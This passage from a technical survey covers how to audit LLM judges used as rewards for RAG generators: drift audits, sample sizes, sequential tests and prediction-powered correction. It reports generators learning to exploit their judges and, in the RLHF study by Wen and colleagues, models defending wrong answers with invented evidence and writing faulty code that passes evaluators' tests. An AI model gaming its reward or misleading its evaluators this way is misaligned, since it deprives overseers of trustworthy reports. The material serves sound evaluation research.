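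Other papers compare the judge with a second language model instead of people. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents that support caregivers, compared its reward judge with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 2,000 conversations from the final model and found a kappa of 0.87 on safety. But two models can make the same mistake. In the reasoning-judge study by Liu and colleagues, trained generators fooled both the reward judge and the closely related gold judge.

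*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) is closer to RAG, because its judge sees a source passage when it scores an answer. The paper states that it has not yet measured its judge's agreement with people, and relies instead on scores that also rise on questions kept out of training. This helps rule out memorisation as the explanation, but a generator that has learned to exploit the judge would do so on new questions too. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) scores how faithfully three trained RAG models reason from what they retrieve. Their training rewarded correct answers rather than faithfulness, so they had no faithfulness judge to exploit.

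People can also compare the trained model's answers directly with the original's. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), language models preferred the trained model's answer in 63.3% of pairs by majority vote, and people did so in 50.7%. People also called more pairs ties, and among pairs with a winner, the trained model won 85% according to people and 83% according to the language models. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the trained model had partly fooled the language models. This kind of test shows whether the answers improved overall, but not whether the judge's labels on individual claims are right.

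*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) comes closest to measuring agreement between judges and people by checkpoint. Three annotators rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from 11 models without knowing which model or training step each response came from. The evaluation judge agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 and 0.81, respectively). But the 0.79 is pooled across all the responses, and the annotators did not check the reward judge.

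| Study | Judge that people checked | Outputs they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Held out | Before and after training, separately | No lower after training |
| Liu and colleagues (CRAFT) | Reward judge | After | 93.0%, kappa 0.78 |
| Amatya and colleagues | Reward judge for one method, held out for four | Before and after, pooled | 84%, kappa 0.65 |
| *R³* | Reward judge | Before | 90%, kappa 0.84 |
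| *CogEvol* | Reward judge | Two sizes of model | Average reward 0.54, human rating 0.25 |
| *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* | Evaluation judge | 11 models, pooled | Alpha 0.79 |

No study in the table reports a reward judge's agreement with people separately before and after training, or at each checkpoint. A developer therefore has no good reason to assume either that agreement survives training or that it collapses. CRAFT's judge still matched people fairly well after 312 steps, with its score making up a quarter of the maximum reward, while Wang's judges deteriorated within 150 steps, with their score making up the whole reward. The studies differ in too many other ways to say that the judge's weight in the reward explains the contrast.

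A developer who only needs to know whether to trust the judge's score for one finished generator can have people label just that generator's outputs. They also need labeled outputs from before training if the judge turns out to be wrong and they want to know whether training the generator made the judge less accurate.

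## How can a held-out human audit detect judge drift?

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) define judge drift in *PromptOps* as a loss of agreement with people while the judge stays fixed. In a held-out human audit, people check for drift by labeling new outputs as training proceeds.

### A protocol

Suppose a developer trains a RAG generator on a judge's labels and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The audit could run as follows.

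1. Fix the judge's version, prompt and threshold, and which passages it sees. Write the annotation rules, including how to treat common knowledge and partly supported claims, and fix those too.
2. Before training, set aside questions. Never use them for training or for choosing a checkpoint.
3. Have the starting model and several checkpoints answer the same questions from the same passages.
4. Split the answers into claims, draw a random sample from each model, and shuffle the samples together so that annotators can't tell which model wrote a claim.
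5. Show annotators the question, the passages and the answer, but not the judge's label.
6. Have a second annotator independently label every claim that the first calls unsupported, plus a random sample of the rest. Settle differences without looking at the judge's label.
7. Calculate the judge's error rates for each model and compare every checkpoint with the starting model.

Shuffling matters because annotators' standards change over time. If they labelled the starting model's claims in January and the final model's in March, a change in their strictness would look like a change in the judge. Some studies already use parts of this protocol. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a script drew the sample, and the experts' sheets omitted the model's name and the judge's label.

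Luo and Gao (2026) at Meta also keep the first reviewer blind in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*. Their agents answer customers using a merchant's catalogue and policies. If the judge and the first reviewer disagree, another reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. Blinding keeps the judge from influencing the first label, but the process can miss errors that the judge and the first reviewer share.

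The second label on unsupported claims prevents a false finding of drift. Suppose the judge's true false acceptance rate stays at 5%, but annotators mistakenly mark 1% of supported claims as unsupported. If 100 in every 1,000 claims are really unsupported, the measured rate is about 13%. If training improves the generator and cuts that number to 20, the measured rate rises to about 35%, because a third of the claims marked unsupported are now annotators' mistakes and the judge rightly accepts most of them.

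### Which error rates to compare

Agreement can stay level or rise while a judge gets worse at catching errors. The first two rows below extend the earlier example in which training removes mainly the errors the judge catches. In all three rows, the judge wrongly flags 3% of supported claims.

| | Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Of these, judge accepts | Agreement | False acceptance rate | Accepted claims that are unsupported |
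|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 20 | 95.3% | 20% | 2.2% |
| After training, easy errors gone | 30 | 15 | 95.6% | 50% | 1.6% |
| After training, more errors of every kind | 200 | 40 | 93.6% | 20% | 4.9% |

In the second row, someone who reads only the claims that the judge accepts is still better off than before, because errors are rarer. In the third row, the judge is as good at catching errors as it was, but this reader meets twice as many. An audit therefore needs both of the last two columns. If $x$ is the share of claims that are unsupported, $s$ the judge's detection rate and $f$ the share of supported claims that it flags, the last column is

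$$\frac{x(1-s)}{x(1-s) + (1-x)(1-f)}.$$

Luo and Gao track Youden's J, which is $s - f$, for similar reasons. In the first audit on live conversations, J was −0.022 for detecting failures that the agent could have avoided, so the judges were no better than chance. They had been in production for over a year, and every measure of their individual parts had looked acceptable. J rose to 0.550 over three later audits, while the team revised both judges and guidelines. For a reward judge, J alone can hide a problem. If false acceptance rises from 5% to 15% while false alarms fall from 15% to 5%, J stays the same, but the judge accepts three times as large a share of the generator's errors.

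### How many claims to label

To detect a change in the false acceptance rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at 5% significance with 80% power, each model's sample needs this many unsupported claims:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. For a rise from 5% to 10%, $n$ is about 435. If one claim in ten is unsupported, annotators have to label about 4,350 random claims per checkpoint to find that many. At the four minutes per claim that Seo and colleagues needed, that is 290 hours for each model, before any second labels. If training cuts the share of unsupported claims to 3%, the number rises to 14,500.

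Larger changes can be detected with far fewer labeled claims. The best judge Wang tested on the smaller generator went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%. Detecting a rise that large takes about 35 unsupported claims per model, or 350 random ones. An audit of a few hundred claims can therefore detect a change that large, but it can't rule out a slower drift.

The formula assumes that claims are independent, but claims from the same answer often share a mistake. One solution is to label only one claim per answer, as Pham and colleagues did.

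### Sampling by the judge's verdict

The judge can label every claim cheaply, and its verdicts can guide which claims people label. The claims it flags are few and mostly unsupported, so people need to label only a small sample of them. Most of the labeling effort should go to the claims the judge accepts, because those include the errors it missed.

The results then need weights, because the audit samples flagged and accepted claims at different rates. Suppose the judge flags 1,200 of a checkpoint's 10,000 claims and accepts 8,800. People label 200 flagged claims and find 150 unsupported, then label 1,000 accepted claims and find 10 unsupported. Each labelled flagged claim represents 6 claims, and each labelled accepted claim represents 8.8. This gives an estimated 900 unsupported claims among those flagged and 88 among those accepted. The judge therefore accepted an estimated 88 of 988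 unsupported claims, a false acceptance rate of 8.9%. Without weights, the estimate would be 10 of 160, or 6%.

Sampling by verdict alone cuts the 4,350 labels needed to detect the rise from 5% to 10% by only about a tenth if the judge wrongly flags 3% of supported claims, because missed errors are still rare among accepted claims. Also using the judge's confidence to choose the sample saves more. If 80% of the missed errors are in the least confident tenth of acceptances, about 2,000 labels per model are enough.

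More than half of those 2,000 labels should still go to confident acceptances, since a generator trained on the judge's scores may learn to write errors that the judge confidently accepts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews where the judge is more reliable, and in one example assigns 33 to the more predictable group of outputs and 61 to the other. A drift audit tests whether that reliability has changed, so copying the allocation from an earlier checkpoint would be risky. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead splits outputs into equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence and estimates the judge's error rates in each group.

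### Audits that people have run

Netflix audited its judges weekly during an experiment with short explanations of why it recommends a title. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe samples of about 300 explanations, divided by whether the system served them immediately, served them after revision or dropped them. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority label was the reference. An alert would follow if the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater.

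The rule triggered no alerts in the five weeks, but it could miss a gradual decline. A standard deviation based on as few as three raters is imprecise, and the more the raters differ, the worse the judge can get without an alert.

This system also optimises mildly against the judge, because the generator can use the judge's reasons to revise a rejected explanation up to three times. Comparing the judge's errors on revised and unrevised explanations would show whether it wrongly passes more of the revised ones. Kong and colleagues applied the alert rule to the whole sample and to new titles. Their raters also found confusing explanations that passed every criterion, a gap in the criteria that the agreement figures didn't show.

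The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a less frequent check on another recommender system's judge. At each major version, experts label recent outputs, and the developers retrain the judge if it has become much less accurate.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, audited a judge during training, using an answer key instead of human annotations. Qwen3 models solved school maths problems, judged their own answers and trained on those verdicts with DPO. Zhou then had the original model, unchanged, judge the answers from before and after training. On 128 test problems, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

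On the full test set, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed near 20% during training, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%. Zhou had kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, its accuracy was about 84% before training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was 9 points instead of 74. In a repeat with a Gemma model, three of five training runs inflated the judge's scores. An auditor may therefore learn little about one run by checking another, even if the set-up is the same.

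### Warning signals that need no annotators

A developer can calculate some signals at every checkpoint and use them to decide when to bring an audit forward.

| Signal | What a change suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of copied words | The generator repeats the passages instead of writing | Close paraphrase, and every other shortcut |
| Answer length | Answers are losing detail or gaining padding | Answers of normal length with worse content |
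| Refusals | The generator avoids questions where it might fail | Vague answers, and whether the passages contained an answer |
| Empty sentences | Sentences pass the check without needing evidence | Supported sentences that don't answer the question |
| Disagreement with a held-out judge | At least one judge is making new mistakes | Mistakes that both judges make |

The first four mainly reveal criterion failures, and only the last helps much in checking whether the reward judge's labels are right. They can give early warning: when Pham and colleagues trained a model with plain GRPO, copying nearly doubled within the first half of the run. Developers need to watch for changes in either direction, because the wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter in Zhou's Qwen experiments, while the affected Gemma models wrote longer answers. Amatya and colleagues recommend always reporting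 the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside published factuality scores.

A held-out judge can be falsely reassuring. Zhou's Qwen judge and a held-out Gemma judge accepted 65% and 76% of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers before training, and each accepted over 90% afterwards. The two probably disagreed less as both got worse. Requiring unanimous acceptance by judges from three model families didn't solve the problem either, since they unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before.

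The second judge's procedure may matter more than its model family. A Qwen judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Similarly, a RAG judge might write down what the passages say about a point before it reads the claim. Zhou didn't test this method on open-ended text, where correct answers can be worded differently.

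### Looking more than once

Each repeated audit adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested the common industry practice of rerunning a z-test on a rolling window after every new observation. This method raised an alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

A developer who plans ten comparisons can test each at the 0.5% significance level. Detecting the rise from 5% to 10% then takes about 740 unsupported claims per model instead of 435.

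Sequential tests let the developer look after every label, and stop early if the evidence is strong. One kind works like a series of bets against the judge. Suppose the developer will tolerate a false acceptance rate of up to 5%. The test starts with a wealth of 1, and each claim that people find unsupported multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda\,(a - 0.05),$$

where $a$ is 1 if the judge accepted the claim and 0 if it caught it. The developer must choose the stake $\lambda$ before seeing $a$. If the true rate is 5% or lower, the multiplier averages at most 1, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to 5%, however often anyone looks.

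With $\lambda = 1.05$, each missed error doubles the wealth and each caught error reduces it by about 5%. If the true miss rate is 10%, the wealth takes roughly 150 unsupported claims on average to reach 20. If the rate is 50%, it takes about ten. The 150 isn't directly comparable with the 435, because this test compares one rate with a fixed limit, while the earlier one compares two measured rates. This simple version needs a random sample, and claims chosen by the judge's verdict would need weights here too.

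Two methods combine sequential testing with judge-guided labelling. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates an average human label, and the one in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) helps decide on a model update. Neither targets the judge's false acceptance rate, so an auditor would have to adapt them.

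Li uses "judge drift" differently, to mean a change in the judge itself, such as a provider silently updating the model behind an API. Li's method detects this by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled answers. Only a change in the judge can alter its scores on these answers. The method detected a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 test runs. It is a good way to confirm that the judge has stayed fixed, but it can't detect drift caused by training, because the fixed set never includes the generator's new outputs.

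### When an audit stops being held out

An audit result is no longer independent once someone uses it to make a training decision. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a false acceptance rate of 10%, and the audit measures each on 100 unsupported claims. The lowest of the ten measured rates will typically be 5% or 6%. A developer who picks that checkpoint and reports its audit result will report a rate just over half the true one. To avoid this, developers can divide the reserved questions into batches before training and confirm the chosen checkpoint on an unused batch.

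Adding audit labels to the judge's prompt or training data has a similar effect. Netflix does this every week, which is reasonable as long as the next audit uses new outputs. Kleinkop and colleagues show why new outputs are needed. They repeatedly tuned judges' prompts on human ratings of customer-service chats, then abruptly changed the mix of good and bad chats. One of their methods had reduced a GPT judge's error by 58% compared with the original prompt, but just after the change, the tuned prompt's error was 12% higher than the original's.

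Human reference labels can also lose their independence. Late in Meta's audits, the reviewers' labels began to match the auditors' on every measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect.

The audit questions need refreshing even if nobody misuses them, because a better generator makes fewer mistakes on old ones. The developer should keep a copy of the starting model and have it answer the new questions too, because harder questions could otherwise look like judge drift.

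### Can training mislead the annotators?

The audit also assumes that people judge a trained model's outputs as accurately as the original model's. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 35 evaluators for questions about long stories and 10 students for programming problems. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The table shows how often they accepted outputs for problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

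| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained models defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

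Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training set-up. The code cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward models were never given the story. They corrected this for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the newer model, accuracy was near chance but the exploitation didn't return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the human study.

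Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but evaluators still accepted more wrong outputs from these particular trained models. A RAG developer could also accidentally recreate the fault by giving the reward judge only some of the passages.

Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a 5,000-token story. Checking one claim against a few passages is easier, so RAG annotators may be harder to mislead, especially if they have enough time and must select the passage that supports each claim they accept. To test this, an expert with no time limit can recheck a random sample of claims from each checkpoint, including claims that the annotators accepted. If the annotators miss more errors at later checkpoints and the judge accepts those same errors, the audit understates the judge's false acceptance rate. Meta adds test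 items with known labels to its reviewers' queues, and an audit can do the same. The items should include real errors from the trained generator, because annotators could catch every obvious planted error and still miss the convincing ones.

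## How can a small human sample correct a judge's scores?

To work back from the share of claims a judge flags, $y$, to the share that people would find unsupported, $x$, an evaluator needs the judge's sensitivity, which is another name for its detection rate, and its specificity, the share of supported claims that it accepts. In these terms, the earlier formula for the flagged share is $y = \text{sensitivity}\cdot x + (1-\text{specificity})(1-x)$, and solving it for $x$ gives

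$$x = \frac{y + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

The denominator is Youden's J. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

The formula gives an accurate correction only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If a developer measures them before training and reuses them afterwards, they may no longer be correct.

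| | Before training | After training, old error rates | After training, new audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the judge flags | 12% | 7% | 7% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Corrected unsupported share | 9.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

The improvement is 3.6 points, not the 6.7 points that the stale correction gave. The uncorrected score fell by 5 points, so in this case the stale correction overstates the improvement more than no correction does. Someone who reads only the claims that the judge accepts is worse off, because 3.7% of them are now unsupported, up from 2.1%.

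Specificity matters even more than sensitivity when errors are rare. After training, false alarms make up about 4.7 of the 7 percentage points the judge flags. If specificity in the audit had been 0.97, the corrected share would be 10.8%, and at 0.93 it would be zero.

A developer can also use the formula in reverse to set a release threshold, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. For the true unsupported share to be below 5%, the judge must flag less than 8.75% of claims under the old error rates, or less than 6.75% under the new ones. The judge flags 7% of the trained generator's claims, so the generator passes under the old error rates but fails under the new ones.

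### Borrowed error rates

Lee and colleagues' correction stays valid if the share of bad answers changes, as long as the judge scores each kind of answer the way it did before. They acknowledge that differences in length or style could break this assumption. Judge drift also breaks it, because drift is a change in how the judge scores answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the effect of using one set of judge error rates for two models. The models answered multiple-choice biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38).

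| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference (explained below) | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using shared error rates made a wrong estimate worse, and the interval didn't reveal the problem. Using separate rates avoided that but produced an interval too wide to be useful. Only the last method got the direction of the difference right, but it overestimated the size. Checking beforehand that the judge is about equally good on both models helps, but isn't enough. On mathematics questions, where the models were practically tied and their J values didn't differ significantly, the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points.

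*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similar problem with image benchmarks. Its estimates of the share of wrong labels in one collection ranged from 42% to 87% when it used error rates taken from four other collections. With error rates measured against human labels, the estimate was 48%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach skips the two error rates and estimates the judge's overall bias directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted labels. For a RAG judge, let $f$ be 1 if the judge flags a claim and $h$ be 1 if people find it unsupported. With $N$ claims that only the judge has labelled and $n$ that people have labelled too, the estimate is

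$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (f_j - h_j).$$

Suppose the judge flags 7.0% of 10,000 claims from the trained generator as unsupported, and people label 1,000 other claims. They find 60 unsupported, while the judge flags 74 of the same 1,000. The judge is therefore 1.4 points too high on the labelled claims, and the corrected estimate is 7.0 − 1.4 = 5.6%. The human labels alone would give 6.0%. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge happened to flag a slightly larger share of the labelled claims (7.4%) than of the 10,000 (7.0%).

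The method is valid however bad the judge is, because any bias in the first average is also in the second and cancels out. If the judge accepts everything, the first average is 0 and the second is −6.0%, so subtracting the second from the first gives the human figure of 6.0%.

The correction assumes that the labelled claims are a random sample of the same kind of claims as the rest, and that nobody used their labels to build or tune the judge. An audit that samples claims by the judge's verdict needs weights. Labels from before training break the first assumption. In the opening example, the judge's estimate was 2.7 points too high before training, and subtracting that from the new 7% gives 4.3%. The true share is 5.7% if the judge has drifted and 2.7% if it hasn't, so the corrected figure is wrong in both cases.

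The 95% interval is

$$\hat{x} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f-h)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}}.$$

The judge can label claims cheaply, so $N$ is large and the first term dominates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses the variance in that term using the judge's error rates. This variance equals the share of claims on which the judge and people disagree, minus the square of the judge's bias. The interval therefore narrows as disagreements become rarer.

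With a poor judge, the corrected estimate's interval can be wider than the interval from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$. It sets $\lambda$ from the data, and the weight approaches zero for a useless judge. The estimate becomes the rate from the human labels plus $\lambda$ times the judge's flag-rate difference (full set minus labelled sample). In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.26, so the estimate is 6.0 − 0.26 × 0.4, or 5.9%.

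The next table compares the margins of error for 1,000 random human labels and 10,000 further claims labelled by the judge. The last column is for a hypothetical judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 on the trained generator.

| Method | Before training | After training | After training, better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.80 points | ±1.44 | ±1.44 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, newly measured | ±2.16 | ±4.52 | ±0.88 |
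| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.68 | ±1.84 | ±0.84 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | ±1.39 | ±1.37 | ±0.75 |

After training, the sensitivity–specificity correction is about three times less precise than counting the annotators' labels. A developer with 1,000 random labels would do better to use the weighted method or rely on the labels alone.

### ARES

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applied prediction-powered inference to RAG. A language model writes questions and answers about the developer's passages, including some deliberately wrong answers. Three small judges are trained on these examples. One judges whether the passage is relevant to the question, another whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and the third whether the answer addresses the question. The judges then score each RAG system, and prediction-powered inference uses a few hundred human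 labels to correct the scores.

Only one of the experiments was about faithfulness. It used human-labelled answers from two datasets in the AIS attribution benchmark. The correction used 200 labels for each dataset.

| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored | 707 | 510 |
| Judge's accuracy | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| Faithful answers, ARES estimate | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| Faithful answers, human labels | 45.8% | 85.9% |

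Both estimates are within 2.5 points of the truth, even though the first judge was poor. This illustrates why the method is safe, but it is weak evidence that the judges helped, because an estimate from 200 random labels alone would typically miss by about 2 to 3 points.

The other experiments tested relevance. With ten real RAG systems on three datasets, the intervals were 6 to 7 points wide on average and contained the true score more than 95% of the time. ARES also ranked nine artificial systems more accurately with 300 labels than a human-only method did with 1,350 (150 per system). Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe this as a 78% reduction in annotation.

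The reduction in labelling depends on using one labelled set for all nine systems, which assumes that the judge is equally biased on each. Fiedler's biology example shows how badly sharing labels between real models can go wrong. The artificial systems were mixtures of the same kinds of good and bad examples, so the test was unlikely to reveal a judge that misjudges one generator's style. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also used the human labels to decide when to stop training the judges, so the labels were not fully independent of the judges.

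### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Even with unlimited labels from the judge, no unbiased method can make a human label worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used alone. They also proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gets a good score. In that case the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The proof assumes yes-or-no labels and a random human sample.

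A model's faithfulness score is the share of its claims that are supported. A judge that accepts every claim would agree with people at the same rate. The limit therefore applies to any judge whose raw agreement with people is no higher than that. Better generators raise the agreement a judge needs to avoid the limit. If 98% of claims are supported, the judge must agree with people more than 98% of the time.

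In the example, the judge agreed with people on 93.6% of claims before training. This was higher than the share of claims that were supported, 90.7%, so the limit didn't apply, and each human label was worth up to 1.82 labels used without the judge. After training, agreement is 91.9%, which is lower than the 94.3% of claims that are supported. The limit of two now applies, but each human label is worth only 1.11, so the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by about a tenth.

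The same correlation explains the poor precision of the sensitivity–specificity correction. Lee and colleagues worked out when that correction beats human labels alone, and with many labels their condition amounts to $\rho^2 > 0.5$. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

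There are some ways around the limit. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could cut the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues also found that using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the reduction stayed below a factor of two when the evaluated model was as good as the judge or better. Reusing old error rates saves far more labels, but it assumes that the judge hasn't drifted.

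### Reporting a corrected score

Raw scores can mislead even when a judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated biased judges comparing systems of equal quality. When judges gave ratings on a scale, false findings of a difference were most common at quadratic kappas of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect agreement. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant. With yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

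Arawjo recommends prediction-powered tests with a random sample of at least 15 human labels. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example would have qualified before training, when its $\rho^2$ was 0.45, but was too poor to use after training, when it was 0.10.

Fiedler suggests reporting the correction method, the source and number of the human labels, the judge's error rates, and what the interval covers. Comparisons between models also need the difference in J, and if these figures look bad, the evaluator should weaken the claim rather than look for a method that gives a better result. For the trained generator, such a report might read:

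The judge flagged 7.0% of 10,000 claims. People labelled another 1,000 randomly chosen claims from the same checkpoint and found 60 unsupported. The judge caught 24 of these 60 (40%, interval 29% to 53%) and wrongly flagged 50 of the other 940. Weighted prediction-powered inference gives an estimated unsupported share of 5.9%, with an interval of 4.5% to 7.3% that accounts for sampling error in both sets of claims.

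Judges whose prompts contain labelled examples need an extra check. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that examples weighted towards acceptance raised measured accuracy on one set of video questions by 26.8 points, while examples weighted towards rejection did no comparable harm. It recommends balancing the examples and reporting the average and spread of results over at least four selections of examples.

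The human labels and the published score may also use different units, such as when people label claims but the published score is the share of flawed answers. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) solves a similar problem for search engines, where people label documents but each score is for a query.

### What correction can't repair

A corrected score is an average. It can show that 5.9% of claims are unsupported without showing which ones, so a filter can't use it to accept or reject a particular answer.

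The correction doesn't help training either. Applying the sensitivity–specificity formula to each answer's score would shift and stretch all the scores in the same way. GRPO's advantages and DPO's pairs would stay the same, so training would still reward unfaithful answers that the judge scored as faithful. Fixing that requires better labels for individual answers, and a generator already trained on the wrong labels would need retraining.

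Correction also can't fix a criterion failure, because the labels are already right. If a generator learns to copy from the passages or to write vague sentences such as "A song was released", people will agree that nearly all its sentences are supported, so the corrected unsupported share will be accurate and close to zero.
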